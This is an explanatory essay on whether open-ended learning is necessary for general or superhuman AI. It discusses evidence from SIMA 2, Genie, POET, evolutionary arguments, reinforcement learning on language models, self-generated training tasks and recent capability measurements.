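It is also unclear how long the agent would have kept improving. The SIMA Team writes that it "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly", but calls the work "initial steps" and reports no run long enough to reveal a plateau like AdA's. The team also reports that the agent has a short memory, struggles with long tasks and controls the mouse and keyboard imprecisely, and setting it more tasks would not fix these limitations.

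### Worlds from a neural network

ASKA is one game, and an agent that keeps practising in it will eventually run out of things to do. Google DeepMind's Genie models might avoid this limit. Genie is a world model, a neural network that generates an environment from a description or an image and then generates, frame by frame, what the player sees after each action. In 2019 Jeff Clune, later a member of the SIMA Team, suggested that open-ended learning might need a space of environments that includes every possible type, and that such a network could provide it. In the abstract for its talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, the team promised "an unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments".

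The SIMA Team tried this on a small scale by having SIMA 2 practise in a set of city scenes generated by Genie 3. The tasks included finding a lollipop in a candy store, and Gemini scored the attempts. SIMA 2 improved on nearly all of the tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also did better on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had not practised in any. This is the best evidence so far that practice in generated worlds carries over to different ones. But the tasks were mostly about navigation, and Gemini again did the scoring. The team also chose the practice scenes and tasks beforehand, so the improvement came from a fixed, varied set and did not depend on an endless supply of new ones.

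Genie 3's known limits make it hard to accept the SIMA Team's claim that Genie has "realized the goal" of a universal world model. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Genie 3 restricted what an agent could do, ran for only a few minutes at a time and could not reliably simulate several agents together. XLand could reliably simulate several agents, and in 2021 Stooke and colleagues used co-players to create much of the variety in their tasks.

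Genie 4 came out on 27 October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi's *Genie 4* (2026) announced more advanced physics, more natural human movement and built-in sound. Google DeepMind's web page for the model, also titled *Genie 4*, describes worlds where agents like SIMA can learn new skills as a future application, but reports no results. It also says that details and objects can drift or change during a simulation, and that simulating several independent agents is still a research problem. Drift could be a serious obstacle to training, because an agent can't learn what its actions do in a world where things also change for no reason. A session currently lasts about a minute, whereas AdA could keep improving at a single task for more than half an hour when it had enough memory and enough trials in training, and SIMA 2 had an hour in the test on ASKA's technology tree.

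## Why do some researchers think open-endedness is necessary?

More varied tasks made the later agents more capable, but those experiments could not show whether AI has to learn in an open-ended way to become general. The case that it does rests mostly on argument, and its supporters differ a lot in how sure they are. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* makes one of the bluntest claims, that AI without creative power "will never be intelligent". Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) were more careful in *Open-endedness*, writing that open-endedness "could be a prerequisite to AI, or at least a promising path", which leaves open that there may be many other paths.

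### Stepping stones

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman work on evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter a population of candidate solutions and select some of them to alter again. Their best-known argument is about what to select. Spelled out as a case for necessity, it runs:

1. The steps towards a very ambitious goal seldom resemble the goal, and nobody can pick them out in advance.
2. A search that keeps only what looks closer to the goal will discard those steps.
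3. An open-ended search will keep them, because it favours whatever is new.
4. General intelligence is a very ambitious goal, so AI will reach it only through open-ended search.

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman. Suppose someone tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those with the best IQ scores. Every bacterium would fail the test equally, so the scores would give no guidance. Scores can also mislead. If a sponsor a century ago had rewarded engineers for heating food faster, they would have built better stoves rather than the microwave oven, which came out of radar research.

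Stanley and Lehman's novelty search algorithm ignores performance and selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones. Stanley and colleagues report that simulated two-legged robots that at first couldn't walk evolved to walk under novelty search, and that they walked better on average than robots selected for how well they walked.

The historical examples support the first premise better than they support the conclusion. The engineers who developed radar had a definite goal of detecting aircraft and ships. According to *Toward Modeling Creative Processes for Algorithmic Painting* (2022), people in many of Stanley and Lehman's own examples also had a broad goal and made unplanned discoveries while working towards it. The two kinds of search are also hard to separate in code. Novelty search, when applied to finding a path through a space, is essentially a variant of a classic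 goal-directed method.

Defenders can accept all this. Nobody had to choose radar as a step towards cooking, because many people were pursuing many goals at once and could borrow from one another. The argument depends on a large, changing collection of goals, though people may pursue each one single-mindedly. But then the objection to goal-directed search applies only to training on one goal or a few. A broad enough fixed set of training tasks might also contain the necessary steps.

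### The POET experiment

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) tested the stepping-stone argument at Uber's AI laboratory in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. Their simulated two-legged robot has to cross a course with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. It earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the attempt. It solves a course by reaching the far end with at least 230 points.

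POET is an algorithm that generates courses and trains walkers for them at the same time. It starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

- It makes random changes to courses whose walkers already score at least 200. It keeps a new course if a walker starts there with a score between 50 and 300, which rules out hopeless and trivial courses, and it gives priority to unusual ones.
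- It trains each walker on its own course.
- At intervals, it tries every walker on every other course. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

At most 20 courses are active at once, and the oldest make way for new ones.

The swaps produced detours of the kind the argument predicts. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a new course with small stumps, where it stumbled until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it went on to score 349. With the same amount of training, the crouching walker reached only 309.

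Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on each of five hard courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same training method and made five attempts per course.

| Course | Best score from direct training (230 needed) |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rugged ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Gaps and stumps together | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers moved forward a little and then stopped in front of the obstacles. Standing still avoids the penalty for falling, and a half-learned jump usually ends in a fall, so training did not get past this behavior.

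Training a walker only on the target course is a weak baseline, so the researchers also tried a gradual curriculum. It began with flat ground and moved the obstacles a step closer to those of the target course each time the walker scored 200. They tried this five times on each of 18 targets. Walkers trained this way often solved targets at the lowest of three difficulty levels but failed at the two higher ones. When the researchers ran POET without swapping walkers between courses, it no longer solved any course at the highest level.

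The results are good evidence that detours can matter, but weaker evidence that open-ended search beats other methods in general, because the researchers took every target from the courses that POET had already solved. They acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to solve a course that someone else picks. The training budgets were also less equal than they look, because the curriculum received as many steps as POET had used on the line of courses leading to each target, not counting the many branches that led elsewhere. However, a single POET run solves many hard courses, so the training on those branches should be divided among them.

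It is also unclear which part of POET produced its results. The version without swaps kept generating new courses and still fell short, so new challenges alone were not enough. But the researchers did not run the opposite test, in which walkers would train on a fixed, varied set of courses with swaps between them. If those walkers had solved the hardest courses, the variety and the swaps would have mattered more than continually inventing new courses.

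Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems might discover capabilities that "could not be learned in any other way". They compared POET with two other methods, both of which used the same training algorithm. Reducing the scoring penalty for falls might have been enough to stop the walkers from freezing.

POET's open-endedness also had limits. Gaps and stumps have a maximum size, so the algorithm would eventually run out of harder courses. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, point out that designers still decide what counts as new or solvable. The follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), says the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

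### Evolution as an existence proof

Stanley, Lehman and Clune all appeal to evolution, which has produced new forms of life for billions of years and also produced the human mind. Clune describes an automated route to general AI, in which an algorithm learns as much as possible for itself, including the network's design, the learning rule and the training environments. Given what evolution has produced, he calls this route "the only approach that we are certain can work".

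The argument is sound as long as its conclusion stays modest:

1. Evolution is an open-ended process.
2. Evolution produced general intelligence.
3. So at least one open-ended process can produce general intelligence.

Necessity would require the further premise that nothing else can, and sufficiency would require that open-ended processes reliably do. Evolution provides neither.

Evolution offers little evidence that open-endedness is sufficient for general intelligence, because only one species among millions has developed general intelligence of the human kind. According to *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), the longest-surviving lineages consistently lack general intelligence, and mass extinctions have not favoured clever species. Evolution can therefore stay open-ended for a very long time without trending towards general intelligence. A low success rate wouldn't matter much to an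 engineer who could recognise the one generalist and copy it, but evolution also needed what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation". Nor can anyone estimate the odds from Earth's history, because intelligent observers could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had produced intelligence.

The same ratio doesn't show whether open-endedness is necessary for general intelligence. Even if every species on Earth were intelligent, that would show only that evolution can produce intelligence, not that nothing else can. Stanley and colleagues argue that nature need not be the only open-ended system, just as birds are not the only things that fly. Aeroplanes fly without flapping, and by the same reasoning, evolution need not be the only source of general intelligence.

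*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) concedes that a process modelled on evolution might yield a large population of specialists. POET produced such a population, since each of its walkers is paired with one course. To avoid this, the paper proposes open-ended learning that produces a single agent at least as generally intelligent as any other. That target is clearer, but evolution is no longer a precedent for it, because evolution continues to produce specialists such as beetles and grasses alongside people.

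Clune thinks the automated route is more likely to produce general AI first, but he does not claim it is necessary. He says he is highly uncertain and that the manual route, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence and then assemble them, could succeed first. His main reason for favoring the automated route is the history of machine learning. Programmers once wrote rules by hand for detecting edges and textures in images, but from about 2012, networks that learned their own features did better. Clune expects learning to replace hand design in the same way for network structures, learning rules and, eventually, training environments.

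Learned features have replaced hand-designed ones, but this trend supports learning in general rather than open-ended learning in particular. For example, vision networks overtook hand-written rules by learning from ImageNet, a fixed collection of images that people had assembled and labelled, without an open-ended supply of challenges.

### Learning from experience

A more practical argument comes from David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Human data can only contain what people already know, and developers are using up the best of it. Silver and Sutton therefore argue that to get much further, AI systems will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

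This argument is persuasive if the goal is to surpass human knowledge. A system can't learn an unrecorded fact by copying, although it may still deduce new facts from old ones. The argument is weaker if the goal is to match people across a wide range of tasks, because the record of what people can do might be enough. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a shortage of good data may prove fairly easy to overcome by training on data that agents generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. But that would be a move in the direction that Silver and Sutton recommend.

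Learning from experience also isn't necessarily open-ended. An agent that plays millions of games of Go against itself learns entirely from experience, yet its world never changes. Clune argues that no amount of self-play at Go or virtual football will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science. The experience has to be broad, but the data argument doesn't establish whether it also has to keep changing in response to the learner.

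The best reason to think open-endedness is necessary comes from the problem of exploration. An agent in a rich world can't try everything, and most of what it could try would teach it nothing, as with most random XLand tasks. It has to seek out what it can learn from next, which changes as it learns. Hughes and colleagues, citing *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, describe this as the problem of learning what data to learn from.

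People can solve part of this problem for the learner. A textbook writer, for example, decides what is worth knowing and in what order to teach it. Such choices can help a learner master much of what humans already know, but nobody can write a textbook on a subject that nobody understands yet. So the exploration argument, like the data argument, gets stronger as the standard for general capability rises above human level.

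Sutton also holds that the world is far larger than any agent and that any fixed model of it will eventually fall short, so an agent must keep learning for as long as it acts. This is a good argument that a frozen system won't stay competent for ever, but it doesn't show that such a system can't be general to begin with. A person who lost the ability to form lasting memories would still have a wide range of skills, but would gradually fall behind. Keeping up requires less than open-endedness does, because an agent could keep relearning a changing world without producing anything that would surprise an observer. An agent can also adapt to some extent without any change to its network, as AdA did in XLand 2.0.

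### Must superhuman AI keep making discoveries?

Hughes and colleagues argue from what "superhuman" means:

1. By definition, an ASI does a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. People build up knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. So an ASI must be capable of open-ended invention, and is therefore open-ended.

The definition in the first premise covers outperforming people but doesn't mention discovery, so the argument also has to assume that the range of tasks includes invention. A system that diagnosed illnesses, drove, translated and played every known game better than anyone would do a wide range of tasks at a superhuman level, even if it never invented anything. Most people would probably hesitate to call it superhuman in general if it couldn't do science, so the assumption is reasonable, but much of the conclusion depends on it.

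Superhuman skill by itself doesn't require endless novelty. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because, as it trained, new versions kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that the experts could learn from. If DeepMind had stopped the training and kept only the last version, that version would still have beaten the champions, even though no new versions followed. Science is different because a discovery is new only once. A fixed set of answers would soon stop being new, so a system that does science better than people has to keep finding things they don't know. The argument that open-endedness is necessary works well for that kind of system.

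Under the 2024 definition, a system is open-ended for people only if they can learn from what it produces. Hughes and colleagues warn that an AI system's creations could become too complex for people to understand, and say that the system would then no longer be open-ended for human observers. This is a difficulty for the claim that every ASI must be open-ended, because such a system might be more superhuman than ever. Hughes and colleagues could reply that it would still be open-ended for a cleverer observer, since the definition allows any observer. But then the claim would no longer imply that people could follow an ASI's discoveries. Hughes and colleagues also want people to be able to follow them, but as a condition for safety and usefulness.

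So the argument is about what a superhuman AI must produce. It doesn't establish how to train one, or whether a system could match people in every area without being open-ended.

In a separate argument about training, Hughes and colleagues say that a foundation model trained passively on human data is unlikely to become open-ended on its own. To make discoveries, a system has to adapt continually to what it has already produced and to what its observers now know. To teach this skill, a dataset would have to record how people arrive at discoveries, including their failed attempts, and people rarely write that down neatly. Hughes and colleagues expect the fastest route to ASI to resemble the scientific method, with a system proposing ideas, testing them and learning from the results.

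They doubt that anyone could efficiently collect a suitable dataset in advance, but they say explicitly that this claim is "not about the impossibility" of assembling one. If somebody builds an ASI, it will have learned from some total body of data. In principle, another developer could save all of that data and train a second model on it, and the second model's training would be entirely static.

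This concession suggests a weaker claim, that an open-ended process has to occur somewhere in the history of a general system, even if the developers don't run one. Human culture is such a process, so a model trained on a fixed library of human writing would get its abilities indirectly from open-endedness. That may well be true, but it gives a developer who already has the library no reason to use open-ended learning.

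Hughes and colleagues also limit their claim that current foundation models are not open-ended to models with fixed training data and a fixed way of responding, as judged by an observer who can model that data. But developers retrain their models on new data, and a model's answers depend on its context. Hughes and colleagues say a model could in principle keep combining ideas in its context in an open-ended way, if something external checked which combinations were valid.

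### Is invention part of being general?

Some researchers argue that even human-level general intelligence requires open-endedness by definition. Stanley and colleagues call open-endedness a core component of what people mean by general intelligence, because humans invent new problems as well as solving existing ones. Cao and Yang find it hard to call a system generally intelligent if it can't innovate on its own.

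Cao and Yang have a particular kind of innovation in mind, which is the creation of new concepts such as number, entropy or gene. They propose a test of whether a new concept $\pi$ is worth having across a family $F$ of tasks. One condition is

$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L'(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L(f),$$

where $L(\pi)$ is the length of the concept's definition, and $L(f)$ and $L'(f)$ are the lengths of the shortest solutions to task $f$ that a limited search can find without and with the concept. Suppose five programming tasks each need 20 lines. A new reusable function takes 15 lines to define and cuts each solution to 12. The total falls from 100 lines to 75, so the function pays for itself. The other condition is that the concept must bring some task within reach that the search could not solve before.

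Cao and Yang acknowledge that existing programs such as DreamCoder, a narrow system that builds up a library of reusable functions as it solves problems, can already invent concepts in a limited way. Their stricter standard requires a system to create concepts in any domain and revise its own criteria for judging them. They say that no current AI system clearly meets this standard.

Very few people meet Cao and Yang's requirement either. Most well-educated adults learned the concept of number from a teacher and have never invented anything comparable. If matching such an adult is enough for general capability, the requirement is too strong. It fits humanity as a whole much better, so it again supports a claim about surpassing people. A researcher may define general intelligence to include invention, but then open-endedness becomes necessary mostly because of the definition.

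### Intelligence as search

In a recent report that Cao and Yang cite as sharpening the necessity claim, Genewein and colleagues, who include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, ask whether more computing power would be enough to turn a human-level system into an artificial superintelligence. They suggest viewing prediction as a search through possible hypotheses and planning as a search through possible policies. On that view, a suitable open-ended search would perform better and better across tasks as its computing power grew. They are claiming that open-ended search is sufficient in theory, not that it is necessary.

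They apply the same reasoning to computable approximations of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a universal agent. These approximations run all possible programs in turn, giving each a little more time on every round. With enough computing power, such a procedure would approach universal intelligence, even though its designers fix it from the start and nobody has to generate new challenges for it. In theory, then, there is at least one alternative to open-ended learning in this report's sense.

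Neither kind of search would be practical by brute force. A chess engine doesn't have time to examine every possible continuation, so strong engines rely on assumptions about which moves are worth examining. These assumptions make a search efficient but limit what it can find. Genewein and colleagues conclude that continued progress will in practice need new ideas as well as more computing power. Those ideas could come from an open-ended AI system, but they could also come from human researchers. Their report describes four possible pathways to ASI: scaling up existing methods, changing to new ones, combining many AI systems, and having AI improve itself. It does not treat open-endedness as a requirement for all four.

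Cao and Yang also say that the report identifies superintelligence with great creativity, but Genewein and colleagues pose this as a question. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing space of ideas, and creating a new space, as the founders of quantum theory did. They suggest that AI's achievements so far, including its new theorems, arguably belong to the first two kinds, and that the third "may be" the mark of a superintelligence. The achievements they cite include an AI-built proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force.

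They come closest to arguing that open-endedness is necessary with a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, another co-author of the report, which they call the abstraction barrier. According to this hypothesis, systems trained mainly on human writing may never get beyond human concepts. Suppose developers trained a modern model on as much text as today's models receive, but the text contained only the science known before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of gravitation. They suggest that a system might have to work from raw observations and test its ideas against the physical world to discover such concepts.

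This thought experiment relies on the reader's intuition about what the model would do. It also proves less than it seems to, because no individual from before Newton's time arrived at relativity either. That took many people more than two centuries of observation and argument. Genewein and colleagues accept that large groups of AI systems might become superhuman even if the barrier limited each one. If the barrier is real, a system would have to cross it to make superhuman discoveries, but not to reach human-level generality.

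### What can one example show?

All these arguments have few cases to draw on. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, calls human intelligence "a sample of one". People have bodies, childhoods and languages, and they descend from an open-ended process. We can't tell from this example alone which of these features a general mind needs and which humans merely happen to have. Bakshi proposes counting a feature as a requirement only if a system without it couldn't become competent in some substantial class of domains, and if at least two independent fields of study support its inclusion.

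By that test, the case for open-endedness is strong in domains such as scientific research, where the task is to keep finding new things, but weaker in translating, driving or passing examinations, where a system needs to perform well but doesn't need to keep surprising us.

A mathematical proof could help make up for the shortage of cases. Cao and Yang describe a 2026 result by Avestimehr and colleagues about systems that retrain on their own output. If retraining never makes possible an output that was previously impossible, the system can't discover anything outside its original range on its own. How much this limits a closed system depends on how wide that range is. A language model that samples freely gives almost every sequence of words some chance, however small, so its harder problem may be finding a good idea among countless bad ones and recognising it. The theorem is also about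 discovering knowledge, so, like the argument about ASI, it doesn't rule out general competence without discovery.

The other remedy is to build more examples. Clune quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who wrote that science has only one evolving system to study, so anyone who wants general laws of evolution will have to look at artificial ones. Clune says the same of intelligence and hopes AI-generating algorithms would reveal which conditions are necessary for it. They could provide only part of the answer, because testing whether open-ended learning is necessary also requires systems built without it.

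### Who is acting on these views?

Several researchers who made these arguments are now trying to build what they described. Silver founded Ineffable Intelligence to pursue learning from experience, and Wojciech Czarnecki, who co-wrote the 2021 XLand paper, has joined it. Oak Lab and Recursive Superintelligence are pursuing related routes. The founders of these companies could be doing so because they think open-endedness is faster, or that too few others are trying it, without believing it is necessary.

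Stanley leads an open-endedness team at Lila Sciences, a company that aims to automate scientific research. *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), the company's profile of the team, reports Stanley's view that open-ended search is "core infrastructure for scientific superintelligence". This claim concerns superhuman discovery, where the case for open-endedness is strongest. The profile opens with a story about stepping stones. As an undergraduate intern at a firm that made industrial diamonds, Thomas Sheppard came across a batch of crystals that looked substandard. Such batches were usually thrown away, but Sheppard kept analysing these because they were so odd.

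## Do language models show that generality can come without open-ended learning?

By 2024, language models could write code, and they could answer questions, translate and summarise in most subjects people write about. They got most of that breadth from training on a fixed body of text. If this counts as general capability, open-ended learning isn't necessary for it, at least across the tasks people do in writing.

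### Breadth from a fixed body of text

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it predicts the next word or part of a word in a huge collection of human writing. The collection doesn't change in response to what the model has learned, so a page on contract law comes up just as often whether or not the model already predicts it well.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains unusually direct evidence that pretraining supplied the breadth. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions from exams in subjects ranging from law to art history. The model averaged 73.7% straight after pretraining. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers determine the reward, then made GPT-4 a better assistant but raised its average only to 74.0%.

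Exams favor a model trained on the textbooks, so the scores are evidence of broad skill but not of efficient learning in Chollet's sense. Still, the exams cover a far wider range of subjects than anything in XLand.

Hughes and colleagues largely accept the counterexample. They class some systems, such as AlphaGo and POET, as open-ended but not general. Foundation models are their only example of systems that are general but not open-ended. They also call foundation models and open-endedness "orthogonal dimensions", meaning that a system can have either without the other. The breadth of a pretrained model refutes the broad claim that no system can become competent across a wide range of tasks without open-ended learning, but it does not refute their own necessity claim, which concerns superhuman AI.

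### Why a fixed dataset can't supply endless novelty

To show that such models aren't open-ended, Hughes and colleagues return to the television that displays only noise. A model can learn the statistics of its dataset, so a capable enough observer can learn them too. If a frozen model then gives a series of independent answers to the same prompt, an observer who makes the same forecast for each will have the same expected error every time:

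$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{for all } T, T' > t.$$

Novelty requires the error to be larger for some later answer $T'$, so the model fails the test.

No person can model all of the training data, so a very knowledgeable model may still seem open-ended to people, much as Wikipedia can. Hughes and colleagues think narrower questions expose the limit, and they give the example of planning, where models at the time often failed to find new solutions that worked. Planning is a weaker example now that models can complete software tasks lasting many hours, but those models have had a lot of training beyond pretraining.

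The argument doesn't support the broad necessity claim. Pretrained models either became general without being open-ended, or became open-ended for human observers through training that never adapted to the models.

### What comes after pretraining

Developers now continue training language models after pretraining. In Patel's podcast discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, describes the current recipe as a Transformer plus reinforcement learning in a growing number of environments. Some researchers also let models generate their own training tasks. These stages differ in how open-ended they are.

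| Stage | Source of the challenges | Do they adapt to the learner? | Is the supply bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly text and images made by people | No | Yes, by what people have recorded |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiers | Problems and environments that developers collect or build | Partly, because problems that are too easy or too hard teach nothing | Yes, until developers add more |
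| Training on self-generated tasks | The model itself | Yes, if the system rewards tasks of the right difficulty | There is no fixed list, but the verifier must be able to check each task |

A verifier is whatever decides whether a proposed solution is correct. In mathematics it may compare the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming it may run a set of tests. The reward for answer $y$ to problem $x$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't. Training then aims to maximise the average reward over the collection of problems $\mathcal{D}$:

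$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model.

A common algorithm called GRPO has the model answer each problem several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each correct answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below it, and the algorithm makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from it.

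So a fixed list of problems has some of the effect of an automatic curriculum. As the model improves, easy problems stop affecting its training and harder ones start to. The rewards vary most when the model solves a problem half the time, which is also where the learnability score $p(1-p)$ used by Rutherford and colleagues is highest. Some algorithms also replace uninformative problems with others from the list. But none of this adds problems to the list, so a model that has mastered it has nothing left to learn from it.

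### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, then the breadth of today's models still comes from pretraining. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning does more than that, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k with a large $k$ roughly indicates what the model can do at all.

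An invented case with two problems shows how the two can move in opposite directions.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

Before training, the model would almost certainly solve A within 128 attempts and would have a 92% chance of solving B. Training has made it four times as reliable, but it can no longer solve B.

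Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of open models, in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the original models overtook them as $k$ grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems at $k=128$ than its trained version. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

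A model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck, especially in hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the models' reasoning on the hardest problems each had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Results followed the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

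They also checked whether the trained model's reasoning was new by measuring how likely the original model was to produce it. That reasoning was about as likely as the original model's own most typical answers. This check used only two problems, so it adds little to the pass@k results.

Within months, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replied that pass@k overrates the original models by counting lucky answers. When the measure requires correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, reinforcement learning helps at every value of $k$. Yue and colleagues' reading of the GSM8K solutions suggests that luck can't explain the whole effect, but they read only a few dozen cases.

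Another explanation is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at the chip maker Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. Its pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. It also solved some kinds of problem that the original model failed to solve however many attempts it had. Its range grew most where the original model was weakest, and stayed the same or shrank on some mathematics tests where the original was already strong.

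ProRL provides the strongest evidence among these experiments that reinforcement learning can add abilities. But it used a fixed, varied collection of problems, so it is better evidence for long and broad training than for an endless supply of new challenges.

The 2026 follow-ups haven't settled the matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can push a model past its limits, though it accepts that standard training can't, because problems the model never solves give no reward to learn from. This argument resembles the case for the XLand filter, which kept an agent on tasks where it could already earn some reward.

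*What Broke & Why* (2026) takes the opposite view, concluding that "RL sharpens. It does not expand." It tested a 14-billion-parameter model on 30 mathematics problems. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall means the model solved 19 problems instead of 20, a difference far too small to decide the question.

On long tasks, sharpening a model's existing abilities becomes harder to distinguish from expanding them. Imagine a job of 200 steps that fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about once in 28,500 attempts, so its pass@k would be close to zero for any realistic $k$. If training raises its reliability to 99.9% a step, it will finish 82% of the time. The model may not have learned any new step, but it can now do a job it effectively couldn't do before. Sharpening could therefore account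 for much of the recent growth in what models can do as agents, even if Yue and colleagues are right about single problems.

Distillation, which trains one model on a stronger model's written solutions, expanded the range of a small model more clearly. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a distilled model beat the original at every value of $k$. The stronger model's solutions are another fixed dataset, so this is further evidence that a learner can gain new abilities without an open-ended supply of challenges, as long as another system already has those abilities.

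### Letting the model set its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed the list of problems altogether in *Absolute Zero*. One model writes small programming puzzles and also tries to solve them, and a program that runs code checks both roles. For a program that doubles a number and adds one, the possible puzzles are:

- Given the program and the input 3, work out the output.
- Given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
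- Given that 1 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 7, write the program.

The system rewards the model for setting puzzles that are hard but not impossible. If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward for proposing a puzzle is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1, \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model earns a reward of 0.875 for setting a puzzle that it solves once in eight attempts, 0.5 for one that it solves four times, and nothing for one that it always or never solves. As puzzles become easier for it, the model has to set harder ones to keep earning the same reward. Of the methods in this section, Absolute Zero comes closest to open-ended learning.

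A coding model with 7 billion parameters improved by 10.2 points on a combined average of mathematics and programming tests after training only on puzzles it generated itself. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model also beat the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected, but by only 1.8 points.

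That small margin matters for the necessity claim because training on a fixed list worked almost as well. Self-set problems replaced a human-made list, which is very useful if such lists are running out. In another comparison, the researchers stopped training the model to propose better puzzles, and its average score fell only slightly. "Zero" refers only to this stage of training. The model had already learned to read and write programs from a vast amount of human text and code, much as part of SIMA 2's breadth came from Gemini.

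The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Clune co-wrote, changes the agent rather than the problems. It starts with a simple coding agent, made up of a language model and the software that gives it tools and instructions. At each step, the system picks an agent from a growing archive. The agent examines its failures and edits its own software, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that can still edit code join the archive, even if they score worse than their parents.

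After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests the repair of real software faults, and in a separate run from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests several programming languages. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, as expected from Stanley and Lehman's argument about stepping stones. The system did worse when it lacked either the archive or the ability to improve the agent that makes the edits.

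This is good evidence that an open-ended search can help, but it doesn't show much about where general ability comes from, because the language model inside the agent never changed. The test tasks also came from fixed benchmarks with a maximum score of 100%. The system searched a very large space of possible agents but did not keep giving them new kinds of challenge.

### What models can do in late 2026

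METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, on METR's earlier tasks.

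Models have also gone beyond known results. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished human work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Neither side disputes that the proof is correct.

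Language models perform much worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. "Open-ended" is used here in its everyday sense, for tasks with no single right answer, but discovery often involves such tasks.

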